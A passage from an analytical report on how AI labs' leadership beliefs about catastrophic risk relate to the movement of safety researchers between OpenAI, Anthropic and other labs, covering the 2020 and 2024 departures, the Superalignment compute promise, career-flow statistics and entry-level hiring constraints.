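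In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei said it was false that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked commercialization. He had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the founders cared about how a company did such things, and whether safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, was suggesting that labs knew professed concern would attract researchers.

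The next year, in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the founders hadn't felt that OpenAI's leadership took seriously the need to build AI carefully. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he attributed the departure to a loss of trust in the leaders' sincerity, not to technical disagreements. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust, Business Today (2026) reported. He also said in that interview that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave.

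These accounts can all be true. People who trust each other and share a view about safety may well distrust a boss who they think only pretends to share it. But Amodei's reasons for being frank changed over time. In 2020 he was leaving colleagues with whom he might later want to cooperate. By 2026 his company was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff. A story about dishonest leaders also suited Anthropic's brand, which people inside the company describe as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to Hagey and Jin.

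Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found that the founders had also quarreled with OpenAI's leaders over power and credit. Amodei resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. He and Daniela kept Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, off the language-model project. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

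Both terms concerned who was in charge, though a person who thinks the chief executive is careless about catastrophe might reasonably want a direct line to the board. There is also evidence that Amodei's worries were real and long-standing. In 2017 he considered quitting when Brockman proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. In his final weeks he wrote a memo that contrasted companies that sell products with companies that do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

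What the first wave shows about sorting depends on which explanation is right. If the founders had gone only by professed concern, they would have had little reason to leave. In the same announcement that reported Amodei's exit, Altman said that OpenAI's focus on research, especially safety research, had never been stronger. But the founders had worked with Altman for years and relied on what they had seen rather than on what he professed.

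If the quarrels were the main cause, the first wave is weaker evidence of any kind of sorting. Some of those who left may have been following a manager they liked. Amodei's circle was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas". The quarrels and concern about safety probably both contributed, and they are hard to separate because the executive most worried about safety also had the grievances and the loyal team.

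### Why founding a lab differs from choosing one

A researcher who picks Anthropic over OpenAI today is choosing between two existing labs whose leaders have a record. In December 2020, Anthropic did not yet exist. Its leaders, who were worried about AI risk, and its first safety staff arrived together, and several people were both.

Suppose the 13 people on Lempel's list had been Anthropic's whole staff on its first day. On the broadest count, seven had worked on or overseen safety or policy, a safety share of 54%. Researchers made up about half of OpenAI's staff in 2022, so Hilton's figures imply a company of about 290 people, with about 10% in alignment and another 5% in policy. Anthropic's leaders would have been more worried than OpenAI's, and its safety share would have been far larger. But none of the 13 had answered a job advertisement or compared the public statements of two chief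 executives.

A gap like this can't show what would happen if another leader became more worried. If Altman had come to share all of Amodei's fears in January 2021, his company would still have been full of engineers and product staff. Anthropic's founding also changed both labs at once. OpenAI lost worried executives and safety staff together, so a before-and-after comparison would show its leaders becoming less concerned and its safety headcount falling, although neither change caused the other.

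A founding also doesn't fit neatly into the demand or the supply channel. The founders created the safety posts, which looks like demand, and filled them, which looks like supply. Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't help here because it takes employers and their missions as given.

Amodei has described Anthropic as a "clean experiment", in which his group tries out its own approach and other companies can copy it or not. It may be a reasonable test of whether a cautious company can survive in the market, but it isn't a clean test of how leaders' beliefs affect staffing, because the people who agreed with Amodei went with him. An experimenter would have divided the staff between the two labs at random, much as Carpenter and Gong divided their students between Obama and Romney.

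One remedy is to leave out the founders and look only at later hires. This makes little difference to the headcount, because the founders can account for only a few of the 40 technical safety staff whom the LessWrong post counted at Anthropic in 2025. The founders' indirect influence on later hires is harder to remove.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI made what looked like a very strong commitment to safety by announcing Superalignment, a team that would find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead the team and try to solve the main technical problems in four years.

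The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

This looked like the demand channel, since OpenAI's leaders professed concern and then paid for safety research. The company also invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, and any who joined would have added to the field. But researchers from the old alignment team moved into the new one, along with people from elsewhere in the company, so creating it raised OpenAI's safety headcount by less than the new team's size.

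*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team got nowhere near that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. OpenAI's leaders also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but couldn't attempt its more ambitious ideas.

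The promise had been vague from the start. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to divide it. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 1% of the company's total in 2026.

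OpenAI's Superalignment team had famous leaders and about 25 other members, so a count of safety staff would have suggested that the company had kept its word. Amodei told Fridman that researchers are sophisticated and look at the substance of what a lab does. The team's researchers knew that OpenAI had not kept its word because they saw how it handled their requests for chips.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting chips. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work. Five sources said that getting chips became harder after this, and sources also said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. On the first account, leaders had meant to support the team,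 but an internal feud limited its access to chips. On the second, they may never have intended to provide what they had announced.

### Who left in 2024, and why

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members. By Kahn's count, the company had lost at least six other safety researchers from various teams in the preceding months.

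Leike gave the clearest reasons for leaving. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", Lazzaro reported. His move is the best example of sorting in either wave, because he did similar research at both labs and blamed the leaders of the one he left. By then Anthropic had a record he could examine. Amodei says the company had paid for years of interpretability research with no commercial value, and had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

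But Leike's case shows that both channels can affect the same person. He left partly because OpenAI's leaders would not commit resources to his work, which is a failure of demand. He then moved to Anthropic because he preferred a lab that would, which is supply. If OpenAI had delivered the chips, he might have stayed, whatever he thought of Altman.

Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had gradually lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He was prepared to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he almost certainly meant it. His doubts began before the board crisis, but he told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the crisis "sort of sealed the deal".

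Others gave different reasons or none. Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders and said he was confident they would build safe and beneficial AGI. He had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, so he may have said this out of politeness. William Saunders of the Superalignment team answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, but he later joined Kokotajlo in publicly criticizing the company.

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, left for Anthropic in August. In *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, Goldman (2025) quotes his explanation that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, return to hands-on work and do research with people deeply engaged in the same topics. He said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". If his account is accurate, Schulman moved for the colleagues and the work,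 but his move would look the same as Leike's in a career record.

OpenAI also fired two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, reportedly over leaks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, recommends listening to Aschenbrenner's account of the dismissal, which is only one side of the story. A dismissal is not evidence of which lab a researcher prefers. If leaders who care less about catastrophe are quicker to fire staff who press them on it, dismissals would strengthen the link between leaders' beliefs and the number of safety researchers they employ, but because of the leaders' choices, not the researchers'.

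The table covers 18 people who worked on safety or related policy at OpenAI and left in 2024, grouped by what they did next. It includes two who left in the autumn: Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, and Lilian Weng, who led work on the safety of its current models.

| Next step | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato | 6 |
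| New AI companies | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Lilian Weng (Thinking Machines Lab) | 2 |
| Nonprofits and independent work | Miles Brundage (AI policy), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI forecasting), Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) | 3 |
| Investing, after dismissal | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1 |
| Uncertain | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe, William Saunders, Jeffrey Wu | 6 |

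Anthropic received between a third and two-thirds of the group, depending on how many of the six uncertain cases went there. Even at the low end, it was by far the most common destination. But it had more safety jobs to offer than a start-up or a small nonprofit, so part of its lead would have existed even if these researchers had ignored its leaders' beliefs.

The people in the table are also better known than the average safety researcher. Well-known researchers can more easily raise money for a company or support themselves independently, so those routes may be overrepresented in the table. The table also leaves out people who stayed, either because they drew a different conclusion from the same events or because they didn't want to lose their shares.

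Some of the moves didn't last. Schulman left Anthropic after about five months to join Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI. Goldman could not establish why Schulman left. In the autumn of 2024, Schulman would have counted as a gain for the lab with the more worried leaders, but by the following spring he no longer would have.

Lowe and Wu stayed at OpenAI through the first wave of departures and left in the second. Both belonged to the seven-person alignment team that remained when Anthropic's founders left, and both stayed for more than three years after that, until 2024. A survey in 2022 would have counted them among the safety researchers who did not follow the founders out. They may have disagreed with the founders at the time, or they may have shared their doubts and acted on them later. In the second case, a study that checked only a year or two after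 researchers lost trust in a leader would miss some of the resulting departures.

The second wave looks more like ordinary sorting than the first did. Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated it and that people were "individually giving up". Those who left already had several labs to choose from, and few of them apart from Sutskever could expect to run one.

### OpenAI's replies and its safety teams afterwards

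Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted the company to focus more on testing the models it was building and less on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. In August 2024 a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

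OpenAI also changed its oversight. In May it set up a committee to advise on safety and security decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, to its board. In September it created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The company disbanded that team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

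The best available estimate of the second wave's effect on staffing comes from Kokotajlo, who said that of about 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI, only about 16 remained in August 2024. He was a critic of OpenAI, and because he had left four months earlier, he was partly relying on what friends there told him. But his total agrees with Hilton's estimate of 30 alignment researchers two years before, and the LessWrong post later counted 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI for 2025. These figures are all imprecise and don't cover exactly the same jobs.

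Kahn's figure of about 25 people remaining on the Superalignment team in May is harder to reconcile with 16 safety staff across the whole company in August. Some of the 25 resigned over the summer. OpenAI moved others to new teams, and whether they still count as safety staff depends on what they did there. Kokotajlo said some had permission to continue similar projects. If he left a few of them out of his count, the number of safety staff fell by less than he thought.

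His count also excludes people who worked on the safety of existing models, so it doesn't rule out that OpenAI was shifting its effort to testing. That shift would still matter to how researchers choose between labs, because the team that disappeared did the kind of work for which applicants probably care most about leaders' beliefs. Scientists who consider fears of catastrophe exaggerated, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, would presumably consider the team's disappearance less of a loss.

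The departures explain very little of the fall in the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety. About 10% of the staff worked on alignment in 2022. Dividing the 2025 count of alignment researchers by the roughly 4,500 employees of early 2026 gives about 0.3%. If OpenAI had kept all 30 researchers, the share would still have dropped to about 0.7%, because the rest of the company had grown so much.

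### How much was a transfer between labs

On the broadest count, seven people with safety or policy jobs left OpenAI for Anthropic in the first wave. Three members of the alignment team had also left by August 2022, none of them for Anthropic, so seven of the ten people who left went there. Among technical safety staff below the executives, two of five did. Nearly all the senior people who left in the first wave therefore went to Anthropic, but a much smaller share of the researchers who worked under them did.

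The table suggests that between a third and two-thirds of those who left in the second wave went to Anthropic. At least four of the 18 (22%), and perhaps as many as ten, left for work outside the AI labs. If the same range holds for the 14 people whom Kokotajlo counted as lost, between five and nine of them went to Anthropic. If Anthropic's safety headcount rose by that many and OpenAI replaced nobody, the difference between the two labs would have shifted by 19 to 23 in Anthropic's favor, with 14 of that coming from OpenAI's loss. The two labs together would have had five to nine fewer safety researchers.

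A shift of that size would make up most of the gap of 25 that the LessWrong post found between the two labs in 2025. But both assumptions are questionable. If Anthropic had a fixed number of safety positions and would have filled them anyway, hiring Leike's colleagues displaced other candidates without increasing its headcount.

The main difference between the two waves is that OpenAI seems to have replaced few, if any, of the researchers who left in the second. After the first wave, it hired until it had about 30 alignment researchers. After the second, the number seems to have stayed near 15, although the company was growing quickly and could afford more. Researchers' distrust can explain why people left, but it can explain the unfilled posts only if OpenAI tried to fill them and failed.

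## What career records show about moves between labs

The two waves of departures from OpenAI involved a few dozen people, many of them well known. Career records cover the thousands of employees who never explain their moves in public. The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks workers' careers partly through their LinkedIn profiles. In May 2025 it reported that engineers were 8 times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

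SignalFire attributes these numbers to the autonomy Anthropic gives researchers, its flexible working, the lack of pressure to become a manager, and engineers' fondness for Claude. It does not mention safety, though the numbers look like sorting because Anthropic has the most outspoken leader on AI risk.

The figures are also getting old. SignalFire (2026) gave no new ratios or retention rates for the labs in its next annual report, published in June. It argued instead that their workforces were coming to resemble those of big technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design.

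### Why a small lab gains from a large one

A small, fast-growing lab will gain staff from a larger one even if nobody cares about missions. Suppose an industry has 10,000 engineers, and every employer hires at random from the rest of the industry. A large lab has 1,000 engineers, a small lab has 200, and each hires 200 a year. The large lab employs 10% of all engineers, so about 20 of the small lab's recruits come from it. The small lab employs 2%, so it supplies about 4 of the large lab's recruits. About five engineers therefore move from the large lab to the small one for each engineer who moves the other way, although they have no preference between the two.

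More generally, let the small lab have n engineers and hire h a year, let the large lab have N and hire H, and let T be the number of engineers in the industry. About hN/T people move from the large lab to the small one, and Hn/T move back. Dividing the first by the second gives

(h/n) ÷ (H/N),

which is the small lab's hiring rate divided by the large lab's. In the example the rates are 100% and 20%, and the ratio is 5. If the small lab hired 400 people instead of 200, the ratio would be 10.

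SignalFire does not say whether it counted moves or divided them by the number of engineers at each lab. In the example, an engineer at either lab has a 2% chance of joining the other, so the ratio adjusted for size would be 1, and an adjusted ratio of 8 would be remarkable. But SignalFire calls some of the shift expected, because Anthropic is "the hot new startup" and Google DeepMind has a larger team, which suggests that it counted moves.

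The table uses growth as a stand-in for hiring, to give a rough idea of what random hiring would have produced. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data of 20,900 research and engineering staff at 10 companies. Since 2022, the number of these staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind.

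| Rival lab | Moves to Anthropic for each move back | Ratio expected from growth alone | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.6 | about 5 |
| Google DeepMind | nearly 11 | 5.6 | about 2 |

By this calculation, OpenAI has the smaller raw ratio but the larger unexplained loss. That is at least consistent with several people saying they left in 2024 because they distrusted Altman, since Hassabis has faced less distrust.

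The factor of 5 depends on the years chosen. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in 2023 while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. At those rates, chance alone would produce a ratio of 2.4, which leaves a factor of a little over 3 instead of 5. On the other hand, labs hire to replace people who leave as well as to grow. OpenAI loses more people relative to its hiring than Anthropic does, so growth understates OpenAI's hiring more than Anthropic's, and the ratio expected by chance should be somewhat lower than the table shows. Some other influences cancel out. For example, two labs in the same city will exchange more engineers than labs on different continents, but the extra moves go in both directions.

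Even a factor of 3 to 5 could have causes other than the leaders' views on catastrophe. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and knew whom to recruit there. Shares in a younger company could still multiply in value. Few employees are ready to leave a lab that has just hired most of its staff, because most of them have only begun to earn their shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months.

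Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, use a better benchmark than growth. Drawing on about 535 million employment records for 2010 to 2022, they compared where AI workers leaving each industry went with where they would have gone if they had spread out like other workers leaving that industry. The same method would work for the labs. If 30% of all engineers leaving OpenAI joined Anthropic but 60% of its departing safety researchers did, the safety researchers would be twice as likely to join Anthropic, and neither firm's growth could explain the difference. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published these figures for safety researchers.

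Li and colleagues also found that firms that had hired more workers in the past went on to hire more. In the United States, a firm that had recruited twice as many AI workers as another later recruited slightly more than twice as many as that firm, compared with slightly less than twice as many in other occupations. The effect is small, and it may only mean that attractive firms stay attractive. Leading firms also lost their positions more often in AI, where about 27% of the most central American firms dropped out of the leading group each year, compared with under 10% in other occupations. Google DeepMind has since declined in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracks fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

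### What the retention rates cover

The retention rates cover people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its group was probably around 100 people, and its lead of two percentage points over Google DeepMind would be about two people. Google DeepMind's non-compete clauses may also have kept some staff from leaving.

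The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large to dismiss in the same way. But the two years after those hires included Altman's firing and return and the departures of 2024, so OpenAI's rate partly reflects one unusual period. The gap is also weak evidence about the labs today. Anthropic grew from roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 to more than 5,000 by November, so most of its staff have not been there long enough to calculate a two-year rate. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left AI labs out of its long-term retention ranking for lack of data.

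Another common measure is the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. OODA Loop reports that SignalFire's figures for engineers in 2025 were 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Zeki's figures for the same year were 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The three companies in both sets rank in the same order, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's, which shows how much the ratio depends on which jobs and profiles each firm counts. The ratio is also higher at labs that grow faster, even when they lose staff at the same rate. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff a year, one that doubles in size hires 11 people for every leaver, while one that grows by 10% hires 2.

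None of these datasets separates safety staff from everyone else. SignalFire's August 2025 definition of an engineer covers software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers and similar jobs, and excludes people who only manage. An alignment researcher with the title of research scientist might not count. Even if all alignment researchers did, they would be too few to affect the result. If 80 engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, 10 moved the other way, and 2% of them worked on safety (roughly Anthropic's share in the earlier table), only about two would be safety staff, and nobody could tell from the ratio which way they had moved.

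### Where well-known researchers went in 2025 and 2026

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a list compiled by software from public reports, names the researchers who made 41 direct moves between leading labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four of the moves were to Meta. Thirteen researchers joined Meta in June 2025, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. SignalFire published its ratios a month earlier, so they don't include these moves. The list covers far fewer people than the 20,900 Zeki tracks, and it favors well-known researchers, whose moves make news.

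Several of Meta's highly paid recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. OpenAI has also rehired people from Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) counts six researchers who left the start-up for other labs, four of them for OpenAI. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and returned in 2026 may have changed their mind about its leaders, or may have left for unrelated reasons.

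Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI. Current and former staff blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Other staff had joined to do open-ended science and disliked being told to build products. Zeki's researchers also suspect that tighter rules on publishing made the lab less attractive, which would fit Stern's finding that biologists valued being able to publish.

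Hardly any of the career evidence concerns catastrophic risk. Meta drew nearly as many people from Google DeepMind as Anthropic did, which would be surprising if leaders' professed concern drove these moves. But most of those people built models or did science, so their choices are weak evidence about safety researchers. In 2024, between a third and two-thirds of the safety and policy staff who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. That is well above the 25% of people leaving Google DeepMind who went there, but the two figures come from different years, and the people leaving OpenAI already had former colleagues at Anthropic.

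### Safety researchers who moved the other way

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from one of Anthropic's safety teams as its head of preparedness, who leads its preparations for severe risks from its models. OpenAI had listed the job with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. A simple version of sorting would not predict this move, because Scandinaro left the lab whose leader was more outspoken about risk. He still seems to have been worried. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes his warning about "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

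The move makes more sense if researchers also care about how much they can achieve. One more person on a large safety team may change little, whereas the head of preparedness at a rival can influence what it releases. Mark Xu had argued for choosing labs this way. Pay and promotion could also explain the move, and Scandinaro's career record would look the same whatever the reason. OpenAI's decision to create and fund the post also mattered, so the demand channel helped move a researcher away from the lab whose leaders were more concerned about risk.

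Lilian Weng, one of the safety leaders who left OpenAI in 2024, also returned in 2026. She said that being a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab had taken a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Axios cites a report that her new work at OpenAI concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If that work is mainly about making models more capable, a dataset that labeled people by their old jobs would wrongly count her return as an addition to OpenAI's safety staff.

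### Resignations from labs with worried leaders

Some researchers left without joining a rival. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He cited several connected crises, not only AI, and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he planned to study poetry. The same week, the research scientist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT, arguing that the business it was building "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Two co-founders also left xAI on seemingly friendly terms, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

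Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where he resigned in September. His move would appear in career records as another engineer choosing Anthropic over OpenAI, but Stanciuc reports that he later accused both labs of recklessness and left the industry. He did not work on safety, but two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

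In October David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team, where he had led work on transparency. In three and a half years at the company, he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as more about culture than missing rules, because rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted safeguards as strict as those at nuclear plants, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

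These exits attracted a lot of attention, but labs lose people all the time. A lab that keeps 80% of its recruits for two years loses about 11% a year. At that rate, a team of 40 safety researchers would lose about four a year even if all of them approved of their leaders. The departures of Sharma and of Benton, who left for METR, therefore do not show that Anthropic's safety staff were leaving unusually fast, and the reasons the two gave are more useful evidence than the number of departures.

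### Do people leave when a lab's conduct changes?

Besley and Ghatak's model suggests why a worker might leave when an employer strays from its mission. In the earlier example, where profit-seeking employers also bid for the worker, the matched worker's net gain of 0.32 just equals what they offer. If the mission-driven employer's conduct halves θ, the mission's value to the worker, from 0.3 to 0.15 and the bonus stays at 0.5, the gain falls to 0.65²/2, or about 0.21. The worker then leaves unless the employer raises the bonus to 0.65.

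Hitzig's case fits this best, because OpenAI changed a specific policy and she named that change as her reason for leaving, although she was worried about users' privacy and trust, not catastrophe. Robinson and Sharma described pressures that had lasted for some time, so it is harder to say what changed. Coxon may have changed his mind about the danger more than about Anthropic. Models were becoming much more capable, and a researcher who concludes that they are too dangerous to build can lose faith in a lab whose behavior hasn't changed.

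The model is worse at predicting where these people went. It implies that a worker who no longer values the mission should move to the employer that pays most, or to one with a better mission. Coxon did not move to a higher-paying employer, and Sharma chose poetry. Besley and Ghatak assume that θ, the value a worker places on the mission's success, is never negative. But someone who thinks a lab is gambling with human lives would rather it failed, so their θ is negative, perhaps at every lab, and leaving the industry can be their best choice. The students in Carpenter and Gong's study who had to write letters for the candidate they opposed were in a similar position, except that they could not choose another job.

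Many more people seem to be worried than have resigned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would put profits first, and several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its delay in training a recent model.

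Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) found that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm. But if the fears are widespread at both labs, they give researchers little reason to move from one to the other. A worried researcher can stay and argue, or leave for a job outside the labs. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, has stayed, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc links such decisions to the belief that if one lab stops, a less worried competitor will take the lead. Retention therefore can't show that staff are satisfied with a lab's conduct, because they may stay only because they think the alternatives are worse.

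Anthropic may nevertheless be losing some of its advantage among researchers who have not yet chosen a lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that some prominent members of that community now regard the company as a threat. Sources including three former employees told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In the same months, Amodei warned about catastrophe more urgently than ever, so a leader's professed concern can rise while the lab becomes less attractive to researchers who share that concern.

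## Whether labs run short of applicants or of posts

Some researchers now trust Anthropic less, but this will reduce its safety staff only if it can't fill the posts they turn down. If plenty of qualified people apply for every post, the lab can hire someone else, perhaps someone who worries less about risk. Similarly, when a leader's warnings attract more applicants, the safety staff grows only if some posts would otherwise have stayed empty.

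### Posts and people

A lab's safety headcount is the smaller of two numbers, the posts it funds (P) and the suitable people willing to fill them (W):

headcount = min(P, W).

Suppose a lab funds 40 safety posts and 60 suitable people want them. Its leader publishes an alarming essay about AI, and the number rises to 90. The lab still employs 40 safety researchers, though it may hire more capable or more worried people than before. If only 25 suitable people had wanted the posts and the essay raised that number to 35, the lab would employ ten more. Funding ten more posts would add ten researchers in the first case and none in the second.

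A lab partly decides who counts as suitable. It could turn a shortage of suitable applicants into a surplus by lowering its standards or raising pay. An empty post therefore means only that too few people who meet the lab's standards will work there for the pay it offers.

A lab with more applicants than posts can also choose people who share its worries. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertises jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. The first quality it asks for is "mission alignment", and it describes the team as convinced that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Such a team could fill up with worried researchers because its managers reject everyone else, even if the applicants had no preference between labs.

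The rule applies to each kind of job separately, because a lab can reject hundreds of beginners and still be unable to find someone to lead them.

### Junior researchers

MATS is a fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program, according to MATS. A language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum standard, and further automated scoring left about 600. Mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen to work with them. About 120 people received offers, or one in 18 of all applicants and one in five of those who reached the last stage.

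Other programs are even harder to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026, about twice the LessWrong post's count of the whole field the year before.

These acceptance rates overstate the competition for places, because the same people apply to several programs. If 1,000 people each apply to five programs with 40 places each, every program accepts only 4% of its applicants, yet as many as 200 people, or 20%, get a place somewhere. The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their staff evidently think most rejected applicants aren't good enough, although the review suggests that overworked reviewers may miss promising candidates.

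A fellowship isn't a job at a lab, either. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, so most people who complete the training find posts, at labs or elsewhere. Places seem to be scarcest for people trying to enter the field.

Jobs for beginners are scarce too. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations in June and judged only 6% of them, about four jobs, accessible to people early in their careers. The share was nearly the same on Anthropic's job board, where most roles have nothing to do with safety. Job listings from 2023 and 2024 looked more encouraging. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that most openings were for people with one to nine years' experience. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since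 the 2026 snapshot counted a job as accessible only if its title was for beginners or it asked for at most two years' experience.

AI may explain some of the rest. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied all of Anthropic's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that juniors made up a smaller share of technical hires as AI agents took on more work. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, that share was 27% in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and about a third of machine-learning managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the company had tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled while the junior share of that staff fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors doubled.

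There are therefore fewer junior posts than junior researchers who want them. A leader's reputation can help a lab hire the best of these applicants, but a lab with a poor reputation could probably still fill its few junior posts from the same pool.

### Senior researchers

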